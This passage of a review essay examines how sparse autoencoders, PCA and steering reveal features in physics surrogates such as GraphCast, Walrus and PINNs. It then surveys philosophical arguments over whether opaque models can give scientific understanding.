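where the precision $P$ is the share of its detections that are correct and the recall $R$ is the share of storm nodes that it detects. The best feature scored 0.48 and the best single unit 0.01. If precision and recall were equal, a score of 0.48 would mean that about half the detections were wrong and that the feature missed about half of the storm nodes. This is still far better than chance. There are about 10,000 nodes outside a storm for every node inside one, so a detector that was always on would score about 0.0002. The feature was active in all the major cyclone regions and followed individual storms, including Hurricane Ida in 2021.

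The SAE was less useful for other kinds of weather. For atmospheric rivers (long, narrow bands of moist air), the best single unit already had a score of 0.30, close to those of features from most of the trained SAEs. No feature scored above 0.1 for blocking, in which a stationary pressure system diverts the usual flow. GraphCast may represent blocking in some other way, or the SAEs may have missed it.

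Many features followed daily or yearly cycles. One was active over deserts in the early morning and another over rainforests during the day. Two rose and fell with the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which GraphCast neither receives as input nor predicts. Ice affects the temperature and moisture of the air above it, so a network could improve its forecasts by inferring where the ice is. But MacMillan and Ouellette say they have shown only a correlation. Polar air gets colder as the ice spreads, so a feature that responded to cold polar air would rise and fall in a similar way. Years with unusually little ice for their temperature could help separate the two explanations.

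Some features matched GraphCast's mesh instead of the weather. MacMillan and Ouellette call these grid-locked features and suggest they come from how the mesh is built. Nodes added early have long links that later nodes lack, so the network may treat them differently. These features are real regularities in the network, but we can't learn about the atmosphere from them.

An SAE can also find regular patterns in an untrained network. When MacMillan and Ouellette fitted one to a copy of GraphCast with random weights, the SAE's features still had daily and yearly cycles, because the weather data passing through the network have them. They compared the 20 most active features from each network by eye. Those from the trained network looked much more like weather patterns, while those from the random network mostly marked particular regions of the globe. An $F_1$ score for the random network's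 best cyclone feature would have been more informative, because it would show how much of the 0.48 came from training.

### Strengthening and weakening Hurricane Ida

A feature that is active in cyclones might be no more than a detector of strong rotation, with little influence on the forecast. MacMillan and Ouellette tested its influence by steering, which means changing a model's internal activity along a chosen direction to see how its output responds. They multiplied the cyclone feature's score by $1+\gamma$, which changes the activity at each node to

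$$v_{\text{new}}=v+\gamma\,\alpha_f\,d_f$$

where $\alpha_f$ is the feature's score and $d_f$ its direction. Everything else in $v$ stays the same, including whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. They started a forecast on 28 August 2021, as Ida began to intensify rapidly, and repeated the edit at each of the 40 steps.

Positive values of $\gamma$ gave a storm with stronger winds and lower pressure, and negative values gave a weaker one. The storm roughly kept its path and still died out over land, except at the largest positive value, $\gamma=0.5$, where it grew out of control and became unphysical. This may be because each edit acts on a storm that earlier edits have already strengthened. The method cannot create a storm in calm weather, because multiplying a score of zero leaves it at zero.

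MacMillan and Ouellette then checked whether the edited storms obeyed physical constraints that GraphCast's loss does not enforce. One was hydrostatic balance, and another was conservation of mass:

$$\nabla_h\cdot\mathbf v_h+\frac{\partial\omega}{\partial p}=0$$

Here $\mathbf v_h$ is the horizontal wind and $\omega$ is the vertical motion, measured as a rate of change of pressure. Any air that flows into a region from the sides must leave it upwards or downwards. Moderate edits largely preserved both constraints and the balance between wind and pressure around the eye. An edit that strengthened only the winds would have broken that balance. Weather networks do not maintain it automatically, and FourCastNet, for example, produces unbalanced storms.

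The experiment shows that the feature influences a storm's strength, but it is weaker evidence that the feature represents a cyclone as a physical whole. Another eight rounds of processing follow the edit, and MacMillan and Ouellette note that these may repair an inconsistent state, in which case the balance in the forecast comes from them and not from the feature. Making edits of the same size along random directions would help to settle this. If those forecasts also stayed balanced, the balance could be attributed to the later rounds.

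### Do other dictionaries contain the same features?

SAE training starts from random weights, so two SAEs trained on the same activity can learn different features. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, trained five SAEs on GraphCast's eighth round and tested them on 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019. The best feature's typical $F_1$ score ranged from 0.345 to 0.512 across the five SAEs. In the highest-scoring SAE, the second-best feature reached only 0.203, but in another SAE the best feature led by just 0.027. How clearly GraphCast appears to have a single cyclone feature therefore depends partly on which SAE is used.

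Liu and colleagues also measured how widely information about a storm was spread. If $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the total score for some property of the storm, the effective number of features is

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

This number equals 4 if four features have equal shares and is close to 1 if one feature dominates. In the first SAE it was 18.5 for the storm's position, 59.5 for its pressure pattern and 703 for its intensity. The figure for intensity is probably too high, because a feature counted if it followed intensity even slightly better than one that was never active. But in all five dictionaries and in every round of the processor, several features carried each property, and some of them carried both position and pressure pattern.

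They also compared the features with the storm's state six hours later, the time GraphCast was predicting. The best position feature matched the storm's present position more closely in the early rounds and its future position more closely in the later rounds. No other GraphCast study comes closer to showing a calculation in progress, with the storm moving forward as the activity passes through the processor. But the evidence is correlational, and a cyclone often moves only one or two mesh spacings in six hours.

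Tempest and colleagues studied a smaller version of GraphCast using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the activity varies most, instead of an SAE. Near a low-pressure trough over North America, the leading direction showed a negative region beside a positive one, and the same pairing appeared at other troughs around the northern hemisphere. In a region of Africa, the leading direction followed humidity. Two of the units that contributed most to the trough pattern also contributed strongly to the humidity pattern. This could reflect a physical link between troughs and moisture, or the units could respond to unrelated things. One of the two was also strongly active over most of Africa, which Tempest and colleagues could not explain.

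Part of the mixing may come from the SAEs themselves. *Beyond Linear Superposition* (2026) argues that applying the same fixed nonlinear function to every feature produces features that never activate, duplicate one another or combine several physical processes. It proposes learning a separate function for each feature. In a test on another weather network, SONNY, 95.2 per cent of the dictionary was in use, though using more of the dictionary does not in itself make the features more physical.

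### Vortices behind a cylinder

Fluid surrogates are easier to check than weather networks because engineers can calculate every property of the simulated flow. In *Interpreting CFD Surrogates through Sparse Autoencoders*, Hu and Liu (2025) studied MeshGraphNets, a graph network that works on a simulation's mesh, after it had been trained to predict flow past cylinders of different sizes. Their sparse autoencoder expanded the 128 values at each mesh point into 1,024 features. They then tested whether the points where the leading features were most active fell in the top 10% for vorticity, a measure of how fast the fluid spins locally.

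| How they ranked the mesh points | $F_1$ score for high vorticity |
|---|---|
| Activity of the SAE features with the largest average activity | 0.60 |
| Overall size of the original activity | 0.55 |
| PCA | 0.49 |
| At random | 0.09 |

Most of the SAE's score did not depend on the sparse dictionary. The network is more active where the fluid swirls, so the overall size of its activity locates the swirls almost as well as the SAE does. When Hu and Liu chose the features by a different criterion, the SAE scored 0.55 too.

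Sparse features may be more useful for correcting a forecast. A surrogate can predict vortices of the right shape that gradually fall behind the real ones, like a clock that runs slow. Hu, Glatt and Liu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization*, tried to correct this timing error without retraining the network. They looked for pairs of features that oscillate together a quarter of a cycle apart, such as $z_1=A\cos\omega t$ and $z_2=A\sin\omega t$. They then rotated each pair by an angle $\delta$:

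$$z_1'=z_1\cos\delta-z_2\sin\delta,\qquad z_2'=z_1\sin\delta+z_2\cos\delta$$

This gives $A\cos(\omega t+\delta)$ and $A\sin(\omega t+\delta)$, the same oscillation advanced in time by $\delta/\omega$. An optimiser set a slowly changing angle for each pair.

Hu and colleagues tested whether they could shift a forecast by eight frames, about a third of a cycle. Rotating SAE features removed 26.1 per cent of the squared error in the velocity along the channel, compared with 16.0 per cent for PCA components and 4.1 per cent for the original units. Even with SAE features, the remaining error was about as large as the target's own root-mean-square value. They used a single simulated flow, chose their settings on that same flow, and took the surrogate's own forecast, shifted in time, as the target. The method has not yet been tested on real measurements.

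They also tried simpler edits. Multiplying features by a constant more than doubled the squared error, and holding them at a constant value made it about six times as large. Adding a constant had no effect. Multiplying by one would have left the forecast unchanged, so the optimiser evidently missed the best factor. But even the best factor can change only the magnitude of an oscillation, not its timing. Multiplication worked on Hurricane Ida because a storm's strength is a matter of magnitude.

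### Two studies of Walrus

Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025), in *Physics Steering*, steered Walrus, the foundation model for physical simulations, without using an SAE. To find a direction for vortices, they used simulations of shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other. In 18 of the simulations the layers rolled up into vortices, and in 10 the flow stayed smooth. Fear and colleagues ran Walrus on both groups, recorded the activity $a$ after the last of its 40 blocks and put the values on a common scale. The direction is the difference between the two averages:

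$$\Delta=\frac{1}{N_{\text{vortex}}}\sum_{\text{vortex}}a-\frac{1}{N_{\text{smooth}}}\sum_{\text{smooth}}a$$

Whatever the two groups have in common cancels out. During a new forecast, they added a multiple of $\Delta$, set by $\alpha$, to the activity at every step and then rescaled the result to the activity's original size.

Subtracting the direction removed vortices from a flow that normally forms them. However, Walrus predicts changes from one step to the next, so an edit that suppressed all change would also have prevented vortices by leaving the flow in its smooth starting state. Fear and colleagues therefore added the direction to a flow that normally stays smooth. Vortices appeared, and they were well formed at strengths of about 0.4 to 0.5.

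They computed two more directions in the same way. One came from flows with the same Reynolds number but different rates of diffusion, and it blurred or sharpened the boundary between the layers. The other came from identical flows sampled at different frame rates, and it made a vortex form earlier or later.

To apply a direction to another physical system, Fear and colleagues averaged it over all positions, which preserved which internal variables should change but not where. The vortex direction from shear flow strengthened convection in a fluid heated from below and added swirls along the shock fronts in a gas. In a simulated chemical reaction, it turned moving spots into spirals. That reaction has no flowing fluid, so they suggest that Walrus may have learned an abstract representation of rotation. But the same reaction forms spirals by itself at other settings, so other disturbances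 might also have produced them. Steering with random directions of the same size would show whether the effect is specific to the vortex direction.

Fear and colleagues judged the results mainly by looking at the predicted fields, and they leave open whether the steered flows are physical. When the direction kept its spatial layout, adding it and subtracting it both increased convection. In shear flow, subtracting it inverted the pressure pattern, although a loss of vortices should have flattened it. Forcing a vortex into a flow that was far from forming one required steering so strong that it badly distorted the pressure and velocity. They also ask whether the edit starts a process that Walrus then simulates correctly, or just makes the output look more like a vortex.

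Rosenfeld and Sonnewald also used shear flow but got a much less tidy result. They trained an SAE on Walrus's middle block, which gave them 22,528 features, too many to inspect one by one. They ranked the features by how closely each one's total activity followed the flow's enstrophy over time:

$$\mathcal E=\int\lvert\omega\rvert^2\,dx$$

Here $\omega$ is the vorticity, so enstrophy is high when the flow contains many intense swirls. The best feature had a rank correlation of 0.85 with enstrophy. To set a threshold, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald shuffled the time order of the enstrophy values 100 times and found that a correlation above 0.30 would rarely arise by chance. About 10 per cent of the features, or some 2,000, passed this threshold, though one of their captions gives 6 per cent. They conclude that enstrophy does little to identify the features that matter.

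The shuffling also made the test too easy. Enstrophy changes smoothly during a simulation, but a shuffled series jumps at random. Any feature that drifts steadily will correlate with any other steady trend. A count of the time steps, for example, has a perfect rank correlation with every quantity that only rises.

Even the highest-ranked features were hard to interpret. Early in two simulations with different Reynolds numbers, the same features were active in very similar places. For instance, one was active in certain channels between the sliding layers, and another in the neighbouring channels. By the later snapshots, the resemblance had mostly gone. A feature could switch from one kind of place to another between snapshots, and it did not respond consistently to similar-looking swirls. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald found no stable match between the features and standard physical quantities,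 but they note that the cause could be their choice of layer or the SAE itself.

They also compared the energy at each wavenumber in Walrus's predictions and in the simulation. Higher wavenumbers correspond to smaller structures. In their reference flow, a single prediction had too little energy at wavenumbers of about 8 to 15 and too much at higher wavenumbers. Errors from earlier predictions could not have caused this, because every input came from the simulator. At other settings, the predicted structures were sometimes too diffuse and sometimes too concentrated. Some of these errors coincided with changes in which features were active, but the relationship remained unclear.

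| | Fear and colleagues | Rosenfeld and Sonnewald |
|---|---|---|
| Part of Walrus | Last block | Middle block |
| Source of the directions | Difference between two groups that people had chosen | SAE trained without labels |
| Test | Add or subtract a direction and inspect the output | Correlate features with enstrophy and inspect where they are active |
| Result | Vortices, diffusion and speed respond, and some directions work in other systems | Features recur only intermittently and match no standard quantity |

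The two results are compatible. Fear and colleagues' method needs only an average difference between two groups of flows, which can exist even if it is spread over hundreds of features whose roles keep changing. Their experiments show that Walrus's output responds to the direction of this difference, but not that Walrus represents vorticity in one stable internal variable. The choice of the last block adds to the doubt because only the decoder comes after it, so a direction there may control how the output looks more than how the flow develops.

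### Comparing a PINN with networks that never learned its equation

In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) trained 36 PINNs, three for each of 12 PDEs, and fitted SAEs to their hidden layers. They also ran every test on "null networks", which were untrained networks of the same shape and PINNs trained on other equations. This comparison is central to their method because any such network computes many smooth functions of position and time, and some of these will resemble the quantity of interest by accident. They rejected the kind of shuffling test used on Walrus because every concept they tried passed it easily.

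The comparison ruled out some results that had looked good. For the spreading of heat, the PINN's error was only 0.1 per cent, but the null networks' features matched the solution and its derivatives just as well as the PINN's. The solution is a smooth bump, which is too easy to match to show what training has added. Over the first six equations, the best SAE feature beat 95 per cent of the null networks for 13 of 25 concepts.

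Equations with sharp fronts gave clearer results. One was Burgers' equation:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}+u\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial x}=\nu\,\frac{\partial^2u}{\partial x^2}$$

The second term, advection, steepens the velocity $u$ into a shock, and the diffusion term on the right spreads the shock out. The PINN outputs only $u$. Patil and colleagues calculated each term from an independent solution and tested whether a linear readout could recover the terms from the last hidden layer. For the diffusion term, the readout had an $R^2$ of 0.66, while 95 per cent of the null networks scored below 0.08.

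Because they had developed their methods on this equation, they tested the methods on three new ones. Before training any PINN on the new equations, they wrote down five predictions with fixed thresholds and stored a timestamped record. All five predictions held, and 23 of the 24 individual checks passed. One prediction was that the readout would recover every advection and diffusion term much better from the trained PINNs than from the null networks. Another was that it would not recover the size of $u$ itself, which any network can represent, much better from the trained PINNs.

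| New equation | Term | $R^2$ in the trained PINN | Level that 95% of null networks stayed below | $R^2$ from a formula using only position, time and output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers, new starting shape | Advection | 0.993 | 0.558 | 0.84 |
| | Diffusion | 0.991 | 0.149 | 0.36 |
| Modified Burgers | Advection | 0.996 | 0.819 | 0.81 |
| | Diffusion | 0.988 | 0.616 | 0.58 |
| Advection and diffusion at constant rates | Advection | 0.999 | 0.763 | 0.96 |
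| | Diffusion | 0.998 | 0.224 | 0.70 |

The last column comes from a later check that was not among the predictions. It shows that much of the advection term can be worked out from the PINN's output alone, so finding that term in the hidden layer is not surprising. The diffusion term is harder to obtain this way, so finding it there is stronger evidence.

The figures of 0.99 and 0.15 come from reading the whole layer. The best single SAE feature for that diffusion term correlated with it at 0.68, compared with 0.52 for the null networks. The layer therefore contains the term almost exactly, but no single feature isolates it.

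These comparisons are good evidence that training on a particular problem produced the encoding, but they do not show whether it came from the equation in the loss or from the shape of the solution. Diffusion is large only where $u$ bends sharply. A network that fits the front accurately needs units that change quickly there, and a combination of those units may also reproduce the diffusion term. A stricter control would be an ordinary network trained to copy the same solution, with no equation in its loss. If the diffusion term could be read out of that network equally well, the encoding would be a by-product of fitting the solution closely.

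Patil and colleagues also removed single features from the hidden layers. When a feature matched a concept, 48 to 49 per cent of the resulting change in the solution fell within the fifth of the region where that concept was largest. For unrelated features that changed the output by the same overall amount, 21 to 26 per cent did. The effect on how well the PINNs satisfied their equations was less consistent. Removing matching features did more damage than removing unrelated ones in the PINNs for heat and for a quantum wave, but much less in one for a spreading population, contrary to the researchers' prediction. It is still uncertain whether the PINNs use these features to satisfy their equations.

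High correlations can mislead, as Patil and colleagues found in PINNs that had failed to learn their equation. In one network, whose error was 98 per cent, a feature had a correlation of 0.96 with $x-30t$, the coordinate that moves with the true solution. But $x$ ranged only from −1 to 1 while $30t$ ranged from 0 to 30, so this coordinate depended almost entirely on time. When they controlled for time, the correlation fell to −0.04, which showed that the feature was effectively tracking time.

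Like the cyclone features in GraphCast, the PINN features depended on the dictionary. SAEs trained from different random initial weights had directions barely more alike than those of two random dictionaries. Their features were still active in similar places, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.86 between the best-matching features, so Patil and colleagues interpret a feature by where it is active rather than by its direction.

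### Have these features revealed new physics?

Treating a feature as part of a surrogate's encoded mechanism requires several kinds of evidence. A correlation suggests a name for the feature, but the name can be misleading, as it was for the clock in the failed PINN. Steering shows that the output depends on a direction, but many directions will change the output if pushed hard enough, so the edit should have a more specific effect than other edits of the same size. A comparison with null networks shows whether training produced the match. Patil and colleagues combined all of these, but on small networks and one-dimensional equations. For GraphCast's cyclone feature, the correlation is good and the edit is convincing, but the comparison with a random network was only by eye. The evidence for Walrus's vortex direction comes mainly from steering.

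None of the studies reports a physical relation that scientists did not already know. Walrus and the PINNs were trained on systems with known equations, so at best their features could reveal unnoticed consequences of those equations. GraphCast is a better candidate for revealing a new relation because its training data include observations of the real atmosphere. MacMillan and Ouellette hope that tracing how its features affect one another could lead to "truly novel physical pathways", but nobody has yet traced such a pathway.

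The way researchers identify features also makes discoveries harder. They mostly compare features with things that already have names, such as catalogued storms, ice records, enstrophy or the terms of an equation. A feature that represented an unknown process would match none of these, so it would remain among thousands of unlabelled features, along with the grid-locked ones and the artifacts of a particular dictionary. To show that it was a discovery, researchers would have to find it again with other dictionaries, show that untrained networks lack it, and use it to predict something about the atmosphere that existing theory does not predict and that observations then confirm. The sea ice features are the nearest example so far, because GraphCast received no ice data, but climate scientists already knew that sea ice affects the air above it.

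## Whether an opaque model can still give understanding

Even if nobody can interpret a surrogate's features, people might still learn about the physical system by using it, though many scientists doubt this. Eos' *Unveiling What's Under the Hood in AI Weather Models* notes that networks such as GraphCast have tens or hundreds of millions of parameters that do not translate directly into physical processes, and concludes that they add little to the scientific understanding of weather. This conclusion depends on the unstated premise that people cannot understand a phenomenon through a model they do not understand. Philosophers disagree about this premise, but they have argued mostly from examples in medicine and neuroscience, which differ from physics surrogates in relevant ways.

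### Evidence that connects a model to the world

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan (2022) argues that opacity does not in itself prevent a model from giving understanding. She begins with an easy-to-follow model that the economist Thomas Schelling published in 1971. Two kinds of coin on a checkerboard stand for two groups of people. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70 per cent of its neighbours are of the other kind, and this repeats until no coin moves. The board ends up segregated, even though the rule allows coins to stay where they are in a minority. The rule is clear, but it shows only how segregation could arise. Explaining segregation in a real city also takes evidence that people there move for such reasons, and researchers found some limited evidence of this about twenty years later. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty".

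She also argues that opacity is often harmless. A program can calculate a factorial, such as $5\times4\times3\times2\times1$, in several ways, and a climate scientist whose model needs factorials does not need to know which one it uses. But someone who did not know what a factorial was would learn very little from the program.

Her main argument compares three medical and social networks:

1. The networks are about equally opaque. One classifies photographs of moles as healthy or cancerous, one predicts 78 medical conditions from patients' records, and one guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces.
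2. People can gain a good deal of understanding from the mole network, less from the records network, and hardly any from the face network.
3. The evidence differs in the same order. Doctors already know that a mole's appearance is connected with cancer. The records network seems to have relied partly on doctors' decisions to order tests, and the face network on grooming and photographic habits.
4. Link uncertainty therefore limits understanding, and opacity does not.

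The comparison supports only the first half of that conclusion. All three networks are equally opaque, so the comparison cannot show what would happen if one of them were easier to read. Testing that requires two models that have the same evidence behind them but differ in opacity, and the reflectance models come close. Small neural networks fitted the same measurements better than the GGX formula did, but only the formula lets a reader see how changing the roughness would alter a highlight. Readability can therefore add to understanding even when the evidence is equal.

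### Surrogates of equations that people already know

A surrogate of a flow solver is connected to real flows through two links. Experiments connect the solver to real flows, and comparisons on held-back cases connect the surrogate to the solver. Engineers can strengthen the second link by running the solver on more cases, so there is little link uncertainty within the tested range. In that range, the surrogate resembles the factorial program, because its users know what it is supposed to compute and can ignore how it does so.

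But in that case the understanding comes from the equations, and the surrogate mostly contributes speed. Sullivan considers a similar worry, that the understanding comes entirely from the evidence and not from the model. She replies that the explanation still needs the model after the link is secure, though she leaves open whether models are only temporary tools. Suppose an engineer uses a surrogate to test ten thousand wing angles and finds that lift rises steadily and then suddenly drops. Few people could have predicted the angle of the drop by looking at the Navier–Stokes equations. The surrogate has revealed a consequence of the equations, but the engineer still needs the physics of how air separates from a surface to explain it.

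The evidence for a link also covers only some conditions. Sun and colleagues trained some versions of FourCastNet on data without strong storms, and these forecast everyday weather as well as the other versions did. This result was good evidence about everyday weather but provided no evidence about Category 5 cyclones.

In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart replies to Sullivan using the example of neural networks that forecast the weather. Beisbart argues that a forecaster who learns from a network that there will be a thunderstorm on Thursday understands why only if they have an explanation of the storm that is at least broadly correct, accept it with good reason, and can draw conclusions from it, including about what would happen if conditions were slightly different. For the network to provide this understanding, it must contain such an explanation. Scientists usually do not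 know whether it does, so they can neither accept the explanation nor use it.

Beisbart accepts that scientists can still use networks to find information that helps explain something. For example, the forecaster could rerun the network with drier air. If the storm disappeared from the forecast, that would be some evidence that moisture mattered, provided the altered weather was still close to the training data. Beisbart considers the two findings compatible because "providing understanding" can mean containing an explanation or helping someone find one.

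### Does the network use the link that people know about?

In *Beyond Classification and Prediction*, Meskhidze accepts much of Sullivan's case but argues that a well-established link is not enough. For example, astronomers have good reason to think that a planet around another star leaves signs in their data, but a network that detects such planets might still be responding to an accidental pattern.

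The orbit transformer of Vafa and colleagues shows that this can happen in physics. The link between gravity and a planet's path is among the best established in science, yet the network predicted paths extremely well and forces badly. Sullivan can answer that her definition already covers this case, since it requires evidence connecting the dependencies a model has learned with those in the world. But to establish that connection, researchers must find out which dependencies the model has learned, and opacity makes that difficult.

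Meskhidze also compares two uses of physics-informed learning to see whether they make networks easier to interpret. One concerns the solar termination shock, a region about 100 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, where the stream of particles from the Sun abruptly slows to below the speed of sound. Moschou and colleagues trained a PINN on data from a gas simulator called PLUTO. Its loss penalised violations of the gas equations and of the initial and boundary conditions. The network had to find an effective value of $\gamma$ in the relation

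$$p\propto\rho^{\gamma}$$

between the gas's pressure $p$ and density $\rho$. If the density doubles, the pressure doubles when $\gamma=1$ and rises about 3.2 times when $\gamma=5/3$. Moschou and colleagues described this as discovering the underlying physics from data. Meskhidze points out that the network estimated one number in an equation that they had supplied.

The other case is gravity close to an asteroid, which a spacecraft needs to know in order to land. The usual method writes the gravitational potential as a series:

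$$U=\frac{GM}{r}\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\Big(\frac{R}{r}\Big)^{n}Y_n$$

Here $M$ is the asteroid's mass, $r$ is the distance from its centre, $R$ is the radius of the smallest sphere around that centre that encloses the asteroid, and $Y_n$ describes how each term varies with direction. Outside the sphere, the factor $(R/r)^n$ shrinks as $n$ grows. But an asteroid is irregular, so a spacecraft descending into a hollow passes inside the sphere. At $r=0.8R$, the factor for $n=20$ is about 87, and the series can diverge.

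Martin and Schaub replaced the series with a network and revised it twice. The first version had one physical condition in its loss, $\mathbf a=-\nabla U$, which ties the acceleration to the slope of the potential. For the second, they changed the architecture so that they could train the network on several conditions at once. In the third, they rescaled the output because the strong gravity near the surface had dominated the loss, and they combined the network with a simple analytic model of gravity.

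| | Termination shock | Gravity near an asteroid |
|---|---|---|
| What the network has to find | One number in a known equation | The gravity field around the body |
| Where the physics enters | The loss | The loss, the architecture and an analytic model |
| What researchers can fall back on | The PLUTO simulator | No standard series that works near the surface |
| Meskhidze's verdict | No easier to interpret, and no need to be | Easier to interpret |

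Meskhidze reaches the first verdict because nobody knows how the trained shock network balances the terms in its loss, which can differ in size by several orders of magnitude. Putting an equation in the loss therefore does not explain how the network reaches its answers. This does little harm, because anyone who wants an explanation can consult the simulator. In the asteroid case, Martin and Schaub watched how the network responded to each change and adjusted it, which made it more likely that the network was using the physics as intended.

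The lack of a fallback explains why someone would want to interpret the asteroid network, but it does not make the network easier to interpret. Meskhidze also mentions a partial fallback, another way to calculate gravity near the surface, though it is slow and assumes that the asteroid has uniform density. The repeated revisions support the verdict better, but they are evidence from the network's performance, and none of the tests Meskhidze describes examined its internal variables. The clearest gain comes from the analytic model, which people can read regardless of what the network beside it does. NeuralGCM is partly readable for the same reason.

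### A trade-off between prediction and understanding

Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction Versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, argues that accurate models of the brain are bound to give less understanding than simpler ones. One example is the decoder in a device that lets a person move a cursor by brain activity. An early decoder calculated the intended movement as

$$\mathbf v=\sum_i r_i\,\mathbf c_i$$

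where $r_i$ is the firing rate of neuron $i$ and $\mathbf c_i$ is the direction of movement for which that neuron fires most. If a "down" neuron fires strongly and a "left" neuron moderately, anyone can see that the cursor will go down and slightly to the left. The method assumes that the neurons' preferred directions are spread evenly, which is false, but researchers used it for nearly three decades. A recurrent neural network later moved the cursor to its targets faster than an improved linear decoder did. Nobody could say in general terms how firing rates and movement were related in the network.

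Chirimuuta's argument has three premises. People understand a system through a model only if they can roughly predict the model's behaviour without running it. Outside simple laboratory tests, neurons respond in complicated, nonlinear ways. And a model that captures those responses accurately is too complicated for anyone to predict in this way, even if someone writes out its equations in full.

She expects the same trade-off in physical sciences wherever simple functions describe a system poorly and scientists want predictions for natural conditions. She does not claim it holds everywhere. Planetary orbits are a clear exception, because Newton's law is short and accurate. Shalyt and colleagues suggest that other exceptions will occur where processes on different scales can be treated separately, which often makes short laws possible. The air in a room contains an enormous number of molecules,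 but they collide so often that temperature, pressure and density describe it well enough for most purposes. Turbulence has no such gap in scale between large and small eddies, so a short, accurate model of the large eddies alone is much harder to find.

The Navier–Stokes equations complicate the argument because they are short and accurate but do not satisfy Chirimuuta's first premise for most turbulent flows. Engineers form rough expectations from simpler pictures, such as treating air as frictionless except in a thin layer next to the wing. This picture is very useful even though it is false in detail, which fits Chirimuuta's further claim that understanding does not require a true description, and that people often understand a complex system better through a simplified or distorted one.

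Results from physics also cast doubt on her assumption that a model predicts better because it represents more accurately what the system does. In the orbit experiments of Liu and colleagues, the network that made the better long forecasts fitted ellipses and largely lacked the force law. The trade-off can also disappear outside the training data. For example, the dark-matter formula that Cranmer and colleagues derived from a network was less accurate than the network on halos like those in the training data, but more accurate on the densest halos.

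### Studying the opaque model

Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, reply that Chirimuuta confuses understanding a model with understanding a phenomenon by means of it. They describe a system whose behaviour depends on five factors. Bob predicts it by adding two numbers, which he does perfectly. Alice uses a better model with five predictors, but she makes slips in the arithmetic and always leaves one predictor out:

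$$\text{Bob: } x_1+x_2\qquad\quad\text{Alice: } 0.8x_1+0.9x_2+0.7x_3+0.2x_4$$

If the third factor changes, Bob expects no effect, while Alice predicts the effect roughly correctly. She has a better grasp of the system than Bob does, even though she has a poorer grasp of her model than he has of his. Crook and Kästner take grasping a phenomenon to mean being able to make rough predictions about it, answer a wide range of questions about it and say how to control it.

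The example leaves out the hardest step. Alice already knows which factor each of her predictors stands for, and a neural surrogate does not tell its users that. Crook and Kästner recognise this difficulty and propose a way round it:

1. Train a network on a task that the real system performs.
2. Test how closely its behaviour matches that of the real system.
3. Take the network apart to find out how it works.
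4. Turn the findings into hypotheses about the real system.
5. Test the hypotheses by experiment.

Their evidence that the third step is possible comes from an image-recognition network. Researchers found that more than 50,000 of its parameters carried out a simple method of detecting curves, and they could describe the method in a few sentences and rebuild it by hand.

Crook and Kästner think their argument probably applies to similar sciences. Physics has some advantages because researchers can calculate every quantity in a simulated flow and change any condition, which is impossible in a living brain. But work on the features of physics surrogates has not yet produced a new hypothesis that passed a test. Crook and Kästner's reply shows that accurate, opaque models need not prevent understanding, though how much these models will add in physics depends on future results.

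The two sides disagree partly because they ask different questions. Chirimuuta asks what a model gives scientists by itself, while Crook and Kästner ask what scientists can learn by combining it with experiments, other models and background knowledge. An opaque network could give little understanding by itself but still help scientists understand a phenomenon when they combine it with these other sources.

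### From laws back to prediction

Shalyt and colleagues argue that prominent AI work has moved in the opposite direction from physics. In their account, physics passed through three broad stages. Ancient astronomers predicted events from repeating patterns, such as the Metonic cycle, in which 19 years are almost exactly 235 lunar months. Kepler and others then found equations that fitted the data, and from Newton onwards physicists derived such equations from general principles. In AI, early programs such as BACON and Eureqa, and later SINDy, searched for explicit equations, but the best-known recent systems, such as GraphCast and the protein-folding network AlphaFold, make predictions without giving equations.

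Shalyt and colleagues call this history an approximate trend that reflects what people have chosen to build, and they note that work on finding equations continues. The human stages don't fit neatly either. Ptolemy thought his astronomy rested on principles, and Kepler presented his work as "celestial physics". James Clerk Maxwell first reached his theory of electromagnetism with the help of imaginary vortices, which physicists later discarded while keeping the equations. For Shalyt and colleagues, progress means covering more phenomena with a simpler mathematical structure, whatever its creators believed.

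The evidence for the reversal is a selection of well-known examples, so it is a better guide to what has attracted attention than to what most researchers do. GraphCast is also an awkward example of a return to the time before laws, because meteorologists still have the equations for how air moves and used them to produce the reanalysis that GraphCast learned from.

The main reason they give for wanting explicit laws is that a law can fail in an informative way. They cite the philosopher Mario Bunge, who argued that a theory relating only inputs to outputs lacks "conceptual handles" for criticism. For example, nineteenth-century astronomers found that Mercury's orbit turns about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's law predicts. Because the law made a definite prediction, the discrepancy revealed a problem with it, which general relativity later solved. A network trained on Mercury's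 positions could simply have learned the extra turning.

The opposing view is that a prediction can be useful without a law that people can read. Its supporters cite the "bitter lesson" of AI research, that methods that use large amounts of computing and data tend to beat those built on human theories. Shalyt and colleagues acknowledge that a model can be very useful even if its picture of the world is wrong, as was the case with early theories of optics. They also consider that some systems may have no simple theory to find, in which case accurate prediction may be the best anyone can get.

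The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* points out that the main American agencies for health and science spend over 50 billion dollars a year, about 250 times the budget of the National Endowment for the Arts. It infers that the public pays for science more for its benefits than for the pleasure of understanding, and would probably accept the benefits without the understanding. It still defends understanding, because a compact principle such as Newton's law can be applied in new areas. It also says that Newton's theory was barely more accurate than Ptolemy's, but this overlooks Kepler, whose ellipses had already made predictions much better.

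Feedback control supports the opposing view when conditions stay familiar. The argument is weaker for a rare fault or a record storm, because people need answers before the relevant data exist.

### Disagreements about facts and about words

Some of these disputes would continue even if everyone agreed on how the networks behave. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, says that a system understands something if it contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, is stably connected to its target and supports reliable prediction. By this definition, deep networks often understand, though in a fractured way that falls short of the scientific ideal. Freeborn could perhaps credit the orbit transformer with some understanding of ellipses. Beisbart asks only whether people understand, so the same network could fail Beisbart's test even if the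 two agreed on what it computes.

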